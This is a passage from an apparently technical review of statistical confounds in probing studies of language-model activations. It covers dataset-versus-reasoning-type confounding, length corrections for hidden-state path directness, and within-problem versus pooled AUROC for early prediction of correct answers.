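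| Dataset and label | Values | Average | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA, deductive | 1, 3 | 2 | -1, 1 |
| ARC, inductive | 4, 8 | 6 | -2, 2 |
| αNLI, abductive | 9, 15 | 12 | -3, 3 |

Before the subtraction, cut-offs at 3.5 and 8.5 separate the three types perfectly. Afterwards, all three averages are zero. *LEACE* proves that when the averages are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. The best logistic regression therefore gives the dimension a weight of zero and assigns each type a probability of one third.

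The theorem concerns the loss that training minimises, not accuracy. In the example, classifying residuals above 2.5 as abductive and all others as deductive gets three of the six tasks right, which is better than chance. Training a logistic regression does not produce this rule, because the rule would have a higher loss than the constant guess.

Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so leaves a little of each dataset's average in place. With 250 tasks per dataset and a penalty of 1, a common default, about 1/251 of each dataset's distance from the overall average would remain, which is usually far too little for a probe to use.

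The values in the table could come from a dimension that responds only to the type of reasoning or from one that responds only to format, and the residuals would be the same in either case. Likewise, if all the English texts in a study came from one dataset and all the French texts from another, residualising on the dataset would reduce a linear probe for language to chance, even though language models distinguish English from French.

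The residuals in the example still have a size of 1, 2 or 3 depending on the type of reasoning, so a nonlinear classifier could recover the type perfectly. In one of the tests where Hamdan and colleagues used the label as the confound, a decision tree predicted whether a bank's customers would sign up for a deposit account. Its AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after the correction. It also reached 0.98 when they shuffled the features before correcting them, which is a sign of confound leakage. When a control variable is identical to the label, the score after the correction can therefore depend more on the kind of classifier than on the original data.

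### What the result supports

The study shows that a probe for reasoning type and a probe for source dataset are indistinguishable on these 750 tasks. Sahoo and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the dataset, and it too reached 100 percent. This was inevitable because the two sets of labels differ only in name, but it is a useful warning because researchers often take each type of reasoning from a separate benchmark. A perfect score in such a study is not evidence that the model represents the types themselves.

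The fall to chance is not evidence that the model lacks such representations, because regressing on the source was certain to remove any linear signal of reasoning type, apart from the small remainder that ridge regression leaves. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal along with format, but they understate the problem by calling the analysis conservative.

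The study also gives a better argument for its conclusion, one that does not depend on residualising. Its labels are imperfect, since some ARC questions may require a mix of reasoning types. If a probe detected the reasoning a task actually requires, its predictions should differ from the labels on some of these questions. The original probe's predictions always matched the labels, which suggests that it detected which dataset each question came from. The strength of this argument depends on how many tasks have the wrong label, which the study did not measure. The argument also applies only to the information that probe used, and the activations could contain information about reasoning type that it did not use.

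The result provides no information about response length, because regressing on the source alone would have given the same outcome. Including length only removed some additional variation within each dataset. Prompt length would have been a more natural control for activations at the end of the prompt, but the regression did not include it.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest a milder analysis that regresses out the number of options and the response length but not the source. In the example, the four-option tasks have an average of 4 and the two-option tasks an average of 12. Subtracting these leaves averages of -2 for LogiQA, 2 for ARC and 0 for αNLI, so a probe could still do better than chance.

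Adding response length as a control could bring the original problem back. If every LogiQA response had 300 tokens, every ARC response 150 and every αNLI response 100, the number of options and the length would together identify the dataset, and the regression would again remove each dataset's average. Real responses vary in length within each dataset, but the less the datasets overlap in length, the closer the milder analysis comes to regressing on the dataset itself.

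### The other tests

Sahoo and colleagues also tried to predict the reasoning type from the number of options alone, and report an accuracy of 33.3 percent, which is chance. They take this to confirm that a probe could easily exploit the number of options. A working classifier should reach 66.7 percent, because every two-option task is abductive and guessing "deductive" for all the others is right half the time. The reported figure therefore probably reflects an error, and it does not support their interpretation.

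A more useful test used only the 500 four-option tasks, from LogiQA and ARC. The probe was still nearly perfect, so it does not need the number of options to separate these two datasets. It could be detecting a real difference in reasoning, but it could also be using their subject matter, their vocabulary or the passages that come with LogiQA questions.

Sahoo and colleagues then wrote a description of each type of reasoning, converted the descriptions and responses into vectors using the model's last layer, and assigned each response to the type whose description was most similar. The assigned type matched the label for 42.5 percent of responses, which they call only marginally above the 33.3 percent expected by chance. They infer that the model uses largely the same strategy for all three types.

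With 750 responses, a gap of nine points is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is still small, but a crude measure could produce a small gap even if the model's strategies differed, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss subtle differences. Inaccurate labels would also lower the agreement. But part of the agreement may come from subject matter, since responses to αNLI tasks tend to discuss hypotheses and explanations.

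In their last test, the researchers tried to change the model's reasoning. They took the difference between the average activations of two types of reasoning at layer 32 and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model attempted up to 15 tasks it had previously failed. The model solved 40.0 percent of them, compared with an average of 31.7 percent when the researchers added random directions of the same size. The p-value was (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286, which means that 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well.

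The random directions are a valuable control, because without them the 40.0 percent might have looked like an effect of changing the type of reasoning. But the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Even if the chosen direction had outperformed all 20 random ones, the p-value would have been 1/21, or 0.048. The chosen direction also combines every difference between two datasets, so any signal specific to reasoning may be only a small part of it. And switching to another type of reasoning does not necessarily help the model solve a task.

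### Designs that separate reasoning type from dataset

Residualising on the source dataset becomes informative when each dataset contains several types of reasoning. Suppose one dataset has a deductive task with a value of 1 and an abductive task with a value of 3, and in another dataset the corresponding values are 5 and 7. Subtracting the dataset averages, 2 and 6, leaves -1 for both deductive tasks and 1 for both abductive ones, so a probe can still separate the types. If the values depended only on the dataset, all four residuals would be zero.

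Devbunova (2026) used a similar design in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* to study whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary requests. Researchers usually train probes for this distinction on benchmark questions and user chats, which also differ in format. Devbunova selected 1,076 of each with similar length distributions, then added the two missing combinations: user requests rewritten in benchmark format, and informal test prompts taken from a dialogue benchmark. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

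| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Tests, informal | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests, informal | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests, benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe clearly followed format, even though matching had largely removed the difference in length from its training data. Unlike the residual analysis by Sahoo and colleagues, this experiment could have had a different outcome. The second probe's success is harder to interpret. All the user requests came from one collection of chats and none of the tests did, so this probe may have detected where the prompts came from.

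In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) built 216 abductive and 216 deductive problems from the same 27 sets of terms, all with three answer options. An abductive and a deductive problem can even have identical premises. For example, if all things that were in the bag are white and these balls are white, the best explanation is that the balls were in the bag, but deduction doesn't establish whether they were. Vocabulary, the number of options and the length of the premises therefore cannot distinguish the two types of reasoning.

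The instructions still differ, so a probe could detect their wording. Using several wordings for each type, and testing the probe on wordings absent from its training data, would reduce this risk. Difficulty is another possible confounder. Without worked examples, GPT-4 solved 41.7 percent of the abductive problems and 72.2 percent of the deductive ones. With eight worked examples, Llama-3-70B had a smaller gap, solving 75.5 percent of the abductive problems and 84.7 percent of the deductive ones.

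*Evaluating Generalization Capability of Language Models* (Sheng, Wen and colleagues, 2025) covers deduction, induction and abduction, with 3,200 synthetic problems for each. Every problem has the same format, in which a model must pick out the sentences that support a given statement, and invented words such as "vumpus" limit the use of background knowledge. But the paper defines an inductive statement as a general rule, while deductive and abductive statements concern a particular individual. A probe could identify induction from the statement's grammar, so it would be better to compare deduction with abduction.

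The benchmark in *Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has deduction and abduction problems in 12 subject areas and an abstract version, each at four levels of difficulty. Researchers could train a probe on some subjects and test it on others, comparing only problems of the same difficulty. Sahoo and colleagues instead propose probing for subtypes of reasoning within LogiQA.

Specially built tasks can also confound the type of reasoning with the kind of task. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) uses logical formulas for deduction, number sequences for induction and backward reasoning from a goal for abduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning, finds a lack of controlled evaluations that test the same models under consistent conditions across all three types.

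### When length determines the label

If every positive example is long and every negative one is short, response length coincides with the label, just as brain size coincided with sex in the four people. Suppose two correct responses have 200 and 400 tokens, two wrong ones have 1,200 and 1,400, and one dimension of the activations is 0 for the correct responses and 1 for the wrong ones. That dimension might encode whether a response is wrong or whether it has more than 800 tokens, and no analysis of these four responses can determine which.

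Residualising on length still produces a score. The regression line predicts about -0.08, 0.12, 0.88 and 1.08, which leaves residuals of 0.08 and -0.12 for the correct responses and 0.12 and -0.08 for the wrong ones. The wrong response has the higher residual in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. These residuals arise because the dimension jumps from 0 to 1 while the regression assumes a straight line. A dimension that detected only length would give the same AUROC, so this score isn't evidence that a signal survived the control.

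Trying to compare responses of similar length exposes the problem, because there are no pairs to compare. The same happens when trying to compare reasoning types within each of the datasets that Sahoo and colleagues used. Comparing attempts at the same problem does not help either if the correct attempts are always shorter.

The missing condition is what statisticians call overlap, which means that both classes occur at the same values of the control variable. Overlap can also be too small to be useful. If only 3 of 500 correct responses are as long as the wrong ones, any comparison at equal length depends on those 3, and a regression that uses all 500 depends mostly on the assumed shape of the relation between length and the outcome.

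Researchers can check whether the classes overlap before they use any activations, by plotting the lengths of both classes or by predicting the label from the control variables alone. If the prediction is perfect, they need different data. They could ask the model for longer or shorter responses, as Han did, until correct and wrong responses occur at the same lengths. The instruction may change more than length, so they should use the same instructions for both classes and compare responses written under the same instruction.

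## Hidden-state paths during reasoning: a correlation that changes sign

Harder problems usually get longer responses, but length does not determine difficulty, so researchers can compare problems of different difficulty whose responses are the same length. A May 2026 study made this comparison for the path that a model's activations follow while it writes. It tested whether models trained to reason at length follow a differently shaped path on harder problems, or only a longer one.

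The study used 500 competitive-programming problems, 500 mathematics problems from MATH, and 500 Boolean satisfiability puzzles, where the task is to decide whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. It compared six reasoning models with baseline chat models from the same families. For example, it paired R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model attempted each problem five times, and the researchers recorded the activations at five layers after every tenth token.

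To measure difficulty, they collected results from 32 language models and fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each language model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b, and predicts that the language model solves the problem with probability 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. The resulting difficulties had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.56 with existing measures, such as the difficulty levels in MATH.

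The study's main measure of a path's shape is directness:

directness = net displacement / path length

Net displacement is the straight-line distance between the first and last activation vectors. Path length is the sum of the distances between successive vectors. Directness is net displacement divided by path length, so a straight path has a directness of 1. A path that goes 3 units east and then 4 units north has a length of 7 and a displacement of 5, which gives a directness of about 0.71.

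A second measure, curvature variability, describes how unevenly a path bends. For every three successive points, the researchers calculated the curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through the points. Curvature variability is the standard deviation of these values along the path. It is high if nearly straight stretches alternate with sharp turns.

### Why longer paths look less direct

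Directness depends on length even if nothing else about the path changes. Suppose every step has length s and a random direction. After n steps, the path length is ns. The squared displacement averages ns², because the random directions cancel out on average, so the displacement is about s√n. This gives

directness ≈ s√n / (ns) = 1/√n

A path of 100 steps has a directness of about 0.10, and a path of 400 steps about 0.05. With one recorded vector for every ten tokens, these paths correspond to responses of about 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. The longer response would have about half the directness even if the model did the same thing at every step.

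Biologists face the same problem when they track cells. *Dynamics of single human embryonic stem cells and their pairs* (Wadkin, Elliot and colleagues, 2016) used the same ratio and found that isolated stem cells moved in a random walk for at least seven hours. Tracking such a cell for four hours instead of one would roughly halve its directness. *In Vivo Motility Patterns Displayed by Immune Cells Under Inflammatory Conditions* warns that a similar measure, the confinement ratio, can be compared only between tracks of similar duration.

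Activations need not follow a random walk, and other kinds of movement give other formulas. Codling and colleagues (2008), in *Random walk models in biology*, classify movement by how fast the average squared displacement grows with time. If it grows as nᵐ, with m between 0 and 2, and each step has the same average length, directness changes as n raised to the power m/2 − 1:

| Movement | m | Directness | Change from 100 to 400 steps |
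|---|---|---|---|
| Stays within a bounded region | 0 | falls as 1/n | falls to a quarter |
| Random walk | 1 | falls as 1/√n | falls to a half |
| Straight line | 2 | constant | none |

The same path can also change category depending on the time scale. Codling and colleagues note that movement with some persistence may look straight over short periods and random over long ones. So researchers can't assume a formula for activations in advance.

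Length affects other measures of shape too. The study also counted how many dimensions account for 90 percent of a path's variance. A path with 50 recorded points can span at most 49 dimensions, so short responses have low counts whatever the model is doing. For reasoning models in code, the median correlation between this count and difficulty was +0.65 before correcting for length and +0.18 after.

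### The reversal

The researchers averaged directness and response length over each model's five attempts at a problem. For each model and layer, they then fitted a regression across problems:

directness = β₀ + β₁ log N + residual

N is the average number of tokens in the reasoning before the final answer. The residual is positive if the path is more direct than the regression predicts for its length. The last step was to calculate the rank correlation between the residual and problem difficulty.

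For reasoning models on code problems, the median correlation was -0.73 before correcting for response length and +0.41 after. Harder problems therefore had less direct paths overall, but more direct paths than expected for the length of their responses. The sign changed in all six reasoning models. The table gives the median correlations after the correction.

| Problems | Reasoning models | Baselines |
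|---|---|---|
| Code | +0.41 | -0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | -0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The study describes a reversal in all three domains, but in mathematics the correlation mostly disappears. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, it went from -0.54 to -0.03. With 500 problems, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.045, so a correlation of +0.05 is hard to distinguish from zero. In satisfiability, the corrected correlation is clearly positive but almost the same for both kinds of model, so reasoning training does not explain it. Only the code results show a large difference between the two kinds of model.

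Part of that difference could come from how the researchers separated the reasoning from the answer. Most of the reasoning models mark the end of their reasoning, but for baselines the researchers had to infer it from signs such as the first block of code. Moving the boundary changed the correlation by at most 0.03 for reasoning models and by up to 0.22 for baselines. Even the larger change is only about half of the 0.45 gap between the medians in code.

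*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) also reports a pattern that depends on the model and the subject. In a reasoning model, activations changed more during correct responses than during incorrect ones, especially in subjects that require reasoning, but this difference was much weaker in a non-reasoning model. The study compared correct and incorrect responses, not levels of difficulty, so it only loosely supports the code result.

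Unlike in the brain-scan study, fitting the regression to all the data at once is harmless here, because a rank correlation involves no training.

### Four ways to subtract length

The regression on log length assumes that directness falls by the same amount each time the response doubles in length. Of the movements in the earlier table, only the straight line fits this assumption, because its directness doesn't change with length. For a random walk, directness falls by 0.05 between 100 and 400 steps but by only 0.025 between 400 and 1,600.

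This mismatch can produce a reversal by itself. Suppose five problems, in order of increasing difficulty, produce random walks of the following lengths:

| Steps | Directness | Prediction from log length | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1000 | 0.0925 | 0.0075 |
| 1,600 | 0.0250 | 0.0382 | -0.0132 |
| 3,200 | 0.0177 | 0.0247 | -0.0070 |
| 6,400 | 0.0125 | 0.0111 | 0.0014 |
| 12,800 | 0.0088 | -0.0025 | 0.0113 |

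Directness depends only on length in this example, and its rank correlation with difficulty is -1. After fitting a straight line to directness against length, the residual's rank correlation with difficulty is +0.40, because the line falls too steeply among the long paths and predicts a negative directness for the last one.

A researcher can detect this problem by checking whether the residual still correlates with length. In the example, that correlation is also +0.40. The May 2026 study ran this check on the code problems and found little remaining correlation for directness, which is good evidence that the reversal in directness has another cause.

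The researchers also repeated the analysis with three other corrections:

| Correction | Assumption about directness |
|---|---|
| Log length | Falls by the same amount with each doubling of length |
| Inverse square root | Is a constant plus a multiple of 1/√N |
| Log-log | Falls by the same percentage with each doubling of length |
| Length-binned matching | Needs no formula, but lengths within a bin must be similar |

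According to the study, the gap between reasoning models and baselines in code remained under all four corrections, though its size varied. The study also measured how closely each alternative agreed with the log-length results, using a rank correlation:

| Compared with log length | Directness | Curvature variability |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse square root | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Log-log | -0.003 | 0.95 |
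| Length-binned matching | -0.62 | 0.50 |

The close agreement in the first row is weak support for the log-length correction, because over a moderate range of lengths, a result that holds under one correction will usually hold under the other. If lengths are spread evenly on a log scale between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, log N and 1/√N have a correlation of about -0.99.

The other two corrections disagree with the first on directness. If the comparison is across models, a value of -0.62 means that models with a strong corrected correlation under one method tend to have a weak one under the other. The study is therefore evidence that reasoning models differ from baselines in code, but it does not establish how much they differ or which models differ most.

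The disagreement may arise partly because the log-log correction measures deviations as percentages. A path that is 20 percent more direct than expected has a residual of 0.02 under the log-length correction if the expected value is 0.10, but only 0.002 if the expected value is 0.01. Under the log-log correction, both paths have the same residual. The log-log correction also has a better theoretical basis, since it fits every movement in the table of exponents exactly, whatever the value of m.

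The study calls curvature variability more stable across corrections, but the ranking of the models is more stable than the size of the effect. For reasoning models in code, the median correlations between curvature variability and difficulty were -0.50, -0.46, -0.25 and -0.02, apparently in the order of the four corrections above, so the effect almost vanishes under the last one.

Curvature variability also kept a moderate negative correlation with length after the log-length correction. Because harder problems get longer responses, this remaining correlation would produce a negative correlation with difficulty, like the one the study found (median -0.52 in the main analysis). Length may therefore still explain part of the reported effect.

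### Partial and semi-partial correlation

The researchers subtracted the effect of length from directness but not from difficulty, so the result is a semi-partial correlation. A partial correlation would subtract it from both. Subtracting it from difficulty too would change the correlation but not the slope of a least-squares regression of difficulty on the residual, which is why Di Cicco could leave the pass and fail labels unchanged.

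For ordinary correlations, the formulas are

semi-partial = (r_DB − r_DN · r_BN) / √(1 − r_DN²)

partial = semi-partial / √(1 − r_BN²)

D is directness, B is difficulty and N is log length. r_DB is the correlation between directness and difficulty, and the other pairs follow the same notation. The study ran a regression on the original values and then used ranks, so the formulas apply only approximately.

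Suppose directness correlates with difficulty at -0.73 and with length at -0.95, and difficulty correlates with length at 0.90. The product of the last two is -0.855. This is the correlation between directness and difficulty that we would expect if they were related only through length. The actual value, -0.73, is less negative, so the semi-partial correlation is positive:

(−0.73 + 0.855) / √(1 − 0.9025) = 0.125 / 0.312 = 0.40

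The partial correlation is 0.40/0.436, or 0.92. Partial and semi-partial correlations always have the same sign, so the choice between them cannot explain the reversal. But their sizes can differ greatly, because a semi-partial correlation cannot exceed √(1 − r_BN²), which is only 0.44 here. A semi-partial correlation of 0.40 would be close to that maximum.

This limit complicates comparisons between models. If response length follows difficulty more closely in reasoning models than in baselines, the limit is lower for reasoning models. The partial correlations could then show a larger gap in code and a gap in satisfiability, where the semi-partial correlations are nearly equal. The study used both approaches. When it trained probes to predict difficulty from the activations during the response, it removed the effect of length from both the activations and difficulty, so those results are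 not directly comparable with the ones for directness.

### What the corrected correlation compares

Length is a mediator between difficulty and directness. Harder problems lead to less direct paths, at least partly by making the responses longer, so the negative correlation before the correction reflects a real effect. The corrected correlation measures only whether harder problems have more direct paths than easier ones with equally long responses.

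Problems with equally long responses may differ in more than difficulty. Suppose easy problems need 2,000 tokens and hard ones 5,000, and a detour adds 3,000 tokens to either. A 5,000-token response then comes from either an easy problem with a detour or a hard one without. If detours make paths less direct and difficulty has no effect of its own on path shape, the hard problems will still have more direct paths at this length. Length is a collider in this example, since difficulty and detours both increase it.

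The study has some evidence about detours. Three language models labelled each sentence of the reasoning on code problems, for example as a change of strategy or an expression of doubt. The researchers then estimated how much of the corrected relation between difficulty and directness is mediated by the frequency of these two kinds of sentence. For both kinds, the estimates ranged from 71 to 145 percent in the four models with R1 in their name and from -6 to 30 percent in the other two reasoning models.

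These percentages cannot confirm or rule out the detour explanation. Each one comes from the product of two associations, one between difficulty and the sentences and one between the sentences and directness. The product is positive if, at a given length, harder problems have more changes of strategy and those changes go with more direct paths, but also if harder problems have fewer changes and the changes go with less direct paths, as in the example. The signs of the two associations would distinguish the explanations.

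The correlation also differs between correct and incorrect responses. In code, the corrected correlation for reasoning models was +0.40 among correct responses and +0.10 among incorrect ones, so the pattern comes mainly from correct responses. In satisfiability, the correlation among correct responses was +0.51 for reasoning models and +0.23 for baselines, a gap that isn't visible in the overall figures.

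The researchers also tested whether the model's linear representation of difficulty produces the pattern. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they used iterative nullspace projection to erase difficulty from the activations on code problems. After three rounds, the share of variance in difficulty that a probe could explain fell from 21.5 percent to 1.2 percent, but the corrected correlation barely changed, from 0.4829 to 0.4828. They conclude that difficulty and the shape of the path are separate consequences of reasoning training.

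This outcome was almost certain because directness depends on distances in all 3,584 dimensions, and removing three directions changes those distances very little unless the path runs mostly along them. The result shows that these three directions do not account for the path's shape, but a model could still use its estimate of difficulty to change its activations in other directions.

In another test, the researchers added the difficulty direction to the activations while the same model reasoned about code problems. The corrected correlation did not change consistently with the strength of the addition, and random directions gave similar results. But the test was noisy. Each of the three types of direction had its own comparison runs at strength zero, which left the model unchanged, yet the correlations in these runs were +0.53, +0.37 and +0.32. The test could easily have missed a moderate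 effect of the difficulty direction.

### A log-log correction for prompt length

*SPARK* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) applied a log-log correction to a different property of activations, called susceptibility. The researchers add small random noise to the input vectors that represent the prompt and measure how much the activations change relative to their size. They had expected unusually strong or unstable responses to this noise near the limit of a model's ability. But harder graph problems have longer descriptions, and susceptibility fell as the prompts grew.

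Their correction fits a regression within each type of problem:

log χ = a + b log T + residual

Here χ is the susceptibility and T is the prompt length in tokens. The formula leaves out a tiny constant that Zhang and colleagues add to χ for numerical reasons. The regression assumes that susceptibility is proportional to Tᵇ. If b = −1, doubling the prompt length would halve the susceptibility. If the expected susceptibility for a prompt's length is 0.02 and the measured value is 0.03, the residual is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The same ratio gives the same residual at every length.

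Zhang and colleagues tested whether the correction improved steering. They selected correctly solved problems with high susceptibility, calculated a direction from the activations on those problems, and added it to the activations of Qwen3-8B while the model solved MATH-500. Accuracy was 82.4 percent without steering, 82.6 percent with a random direction, 83.8 percent with problems selected by raw susceptibility, and 84.8 percent with problems selected by the residual.

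The correction therefore raised accuracy by one percentage point, or five of the 500 problems, which could easily be due to chance. A gain in accuracy would also be only indirect evidence that the residual no longer depends on prompt length. Plotting the residuals against prompt length, as the May 2026 study did with response length, would test this directly and show whether a single power law fits both short and long prompts.

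## Early prediction of success: comparing attempts at the same problem

Responses of equal length can be attempts at problems of very different difficulty. A probe can therefore predict success by detecting how hard the problem is, even if it detects nothing about how the particular attempt is going. This possibility matters most when the probe uses only the first few tokens of a response, before the model has done much work on the problem.

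In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, attempt 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH, once each. At fixed positions between token 4 and token 512, David combined the final-layer activations of the last four tokens and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the finished response would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 at token 4 and stayed around 0.8 until about token 100. David concludes that the model assesses its own chances of success after only a few tokens.

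Difficulty alone could produce much of this score. The model solved 85.1 percent of the easy problems and 32.1 percent of the hard ones, so easy problems account for 72.6 percent of the correct responses but only 18.0 percent of the wrong ones. Scoring each response only by whether its problem is easy or hard would therefore give an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.726 − 0.180)/2, or 0.77. Within the groups, David's probe still reached 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones at token 4. But problems in the same group also differ in difficulty, so these figures don't rule out difficulty as the explanation.

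David compared the probe with a baseline that used the entropy of the next token and the length of the text so far. This baseline reached at most 0.59. All responses that reach token 8 have the same length at that point, so the baseline contains no information about a response's final length and little about how hard its problem is.

### Later positions lose the short responses

Only responses with at least 512 tokens can contribute to the results at token 512. David had 1,500 responses at token 4 and 566 at token 512, and the remaining ones were mostly attempts at hard problems. If only hard problems were left, the score based on the two groups would fall from 0.77 to 0.5, even with no change in the activations. David therefore attributes the probe's decline at later positions to the changing sample, not to a fading signal.

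Using the same responses at every position avoids this problem. When David kept only responses with long reasoning, the AUROC at early positions stayed above 0.84. The positions are then comparable, but the results apply only to problems that lead to long responses.

David also limited generation to 512 new tokens. The accuracies above imply about 621 wrong responses, and 566 responses reached token 512. If most of those 566 ran out of tokens before stating an answer, "correct" in this dataset largely means "finished in time", and a probe could predict correctness by predicting length. David does not report how many responses were cut off by the limit.

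### Same-problem and different-problem pairs

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows exactly how difficulty enters a pooled AUROC. Each pair of one correct and one wrong response comes either from the same problem or from two different problems, so the average over all pairs splits into two parts:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. *Within* is the average over those pairs, and *between* is the average over the others. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) had already made the same kind of split for clusters in general.

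Suppose problem A has three correct attempts and one wrong one, problem B has one correct attempt and three wrong ones, and every attempt at A gets a higher score than every attempt at B.

| Correct attempt | Wrong attempt | Pairs | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 |
| B | A | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| A | A | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1.5 |
| B | B | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1.5 |

The score ranks 9 of the 10 different-problem pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.9. The 6 same-problem pairs are all ties, which count as half correct, so their AUROC is 0.5. The overall AUROC is 12 out of 16, or 0.75, although the score contains no information about any individual attempt.

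Any score that depends only on the problem has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5, so a value above 0.5 must come from differences between attempts at the same problem. David's study has only one attempt per problem, so it has no same-problem pairs and λ is zero. Even a very high pooled AUROC in such a study is not enough by itself to establish that the probe detects how an attempt is going.

Sampling several attempts per problem hardly changes the pooled AUROC, because pairs of attempts at different problems still vastly outnumber pairs at the same problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) evaluated measures of a model's certainty about its tokens and found that 99.05 percent of pairs came from different problems. One measure, the logit gap, had an AUROC of 0.801 on those pairs, 0.583 on same-problem pairs, and 0.799 on all pairs pooled. Researchers therefore have to calculate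 the within-problem AUROC separately.

### The same probe within problems

Bulut compared attempts at the same problem for a reconstruction of David's probe. He used a public collection of 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. The collection contained only text, so he ran the recorded responses through a compressed version of the model to obtain the activations. He trained the probe on some problems and tested it on others.

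At token 4, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 on a set with eight attempts per problem, close to David's 0.84. Bulut tested the same probe on all 256 attempts at the 22 problems with enough correct and wrong responses. Within these problems, its AUROC was 0.496 (95 percent interval, 0.466 to 0.527). It was also indistinguishable from chance at the nine later positions he tested, up to token 512.

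Nearly all of the pooled result therefore came from differences between problems. The interval is narrow enough to rule out an average within-problem AUROC of 0.6 for this probe, which is much stronger evidence than merely failing to find a signal. But compressing the model may have removed some subtle information from the activations.

The reconstruction's results also differ from David's at later token positions. Bulut's pooled AUROC fell to 0.678 at token 8 and 0.586 at token 16, while David's remained around 0.8. Responses ending early cannot explain Bulut's decline, because none in his sample ended before token 128. Bulut suggests that activations at the first few tokens still carry information about the question, which fades as the model writes. David's much tighter token limit may explain why his probe's performance did not decline as quickly, since it would have made success depend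 more on length. His larger number of problems may also have helped the probe learn to detect difficulty.

### Averaging over problems

The within-problem AUROC is an average over problems, so it depends on how the problems are weighted. Bulut's main result, 0.496, weights each problem by its number of failures. Weighting by the number of same-problem pairs gives 0.515, with an interval from 0.481 to 0.562. The formula for the pooled AUROC holds only with the pair weighting.

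The choice can matter much more than it did here. One of Bulut's problems had 18 failures in 256 attempts and another had 223. Suppose a probe's AUROC is 0.9 on the problem with few failures and 0.5 on the other:

| Weighting | Problem with 18 failures | Problem with 223 failures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Number of failures | 18 | 223 | 0.53 |
| Number of pairs | 18 × 238 = 4,284 | 223 × 33 = 7,359 | 0.65 |

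Weighting by failures measures how well the probe detects a typical failure. Most failures come from hard problems, so this weighting can hide a strong signal on problems the model usually solves. Weighting by success-failure pairs gives the most influence to problems with about as many successes as failures.

### Subtracting each problem's average

A probe trained on all responses together may miss a within-problem signal because differences between problems dominate its training. In the example with problems A and B, suppose one dimension of the activations has these values:

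| | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | Problem average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10, 10, 10 | 12 | 10.5 |
| Problem B | 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 2.5 |

Within each problem, the wrong attempts have higher values. But across both problems the correct attempts average 7.75 and the wrong ones 5.25, so a probe trained on this dimension learns that high values mean success and ranks the wrong attempt above the correct one in every same-problem pair. Subtracting each problem's average leaves -0.5 for correct attempts and 1.5 for wrong ones at problem A, and -1.5 and 0.5 at problem B. The correct attempts now average -0.75 and the wrong ones 0.75, so a new probe correctly learns that lower values mean success.

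Subtracting each problem's mean is the same operation as residualising on the source dataset, with problems in place of datasets. It is informative here because each problem has both successful and failed attempts. With a linear probe, the subtraction matters only during training, because at test time it shifts the scores of all attempts at a problem by the same amount and so leaves their order unchanged.

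When Bulut trained a probe this way and tested it on other problems, its within-problem AUROC was 0.490 at token 4, 0.556 at token 32, and between 0.52 and 0.54 at later positions. Shuffling the labels within problems gave averages between 0.47 and 0.54 at the four positions he checked, so only the value at token 32 stands out, and only slightly. This small signal also calls for caution because he ran the analysis after seeing the main results.

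*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) applies the same subtraction to diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing one at a time. It chooses the layer with the highest within-problem AUROC and reports that same score. The highest score among many layers will usually be somewhat above 0.5 even if no layer contains a signal, so researchers should choose the layer on separate problems.

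### Question-only baselines

If a dataset has only one attempt per problem, researchers can instead test whether a probe adds anything to a question-only baseline, which predicts success using only what is known before the response begins. Bulut did this with 89 MATH problems and two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. His baseline used the problem's official difficulty level and topic, simple statistics of its text, and which model was answering.

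On problems held out for a single final test, the baseline predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measures from the first 512 tokens, including entropy and changes in the activations, raised the AUROC to 0.85. The interval for the gain runs from -0.054 to 0.167, so the test could not rule out a substantial improvement. The test used summaries of the activations, and a probe on the full vectors might find more.

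A stronger measure of difficulty is how often the model solves the same problem in its other attempts. On 192,315 responses by DeepSeek-R1, this pass rate predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873, even though most problems had only one other attempt. The pass rate over the 255 other attempts at the same problem scored 0.981 on the pooled set where the reconstructed probe scored 0.849. Difficulty alone can therefore match or exceed many published probe scores.

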